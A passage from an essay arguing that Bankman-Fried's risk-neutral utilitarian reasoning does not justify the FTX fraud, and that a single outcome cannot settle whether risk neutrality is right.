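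The customers had also not joined a game that could double their money. They would get their deposits back if the investments succeeded and lose them if the investments failed, whereas everyone in Cowen's game shares the gain as well as the loss. A utilitarian who counted everyone's interests equally would have had to count the customers' losses in full, along with the damage that fraud does to trust, so linear utility does not by itself justify what Bankman-Fried did.

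A single outcome, whether bankruptcy or success, cannot show whether risk neutrality is right. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction does not establish that his philosophy led him to commit fraud, since people with no interest in utilitarianism commit it too. The mathematical case against repeated all-or-nothing bets was just as strong before FTX failed.

The case gives some reason to worry about people who apply this reasoning to other people's money. Bankman-Fried told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected people who set out to help the world to be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful." Risk-neutral betting produces that spread of results, and people who depend on the bettor may prefer a narrower one. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had interviewed him as a positive example of someone pursuing an ambitious, high-impact career, and withdrew its endorsement after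 FTX collapsed. Until then, his admirers were like the neighbours in Taleb's roulette story, who see the winner's fortune but not the risk he took to get it.
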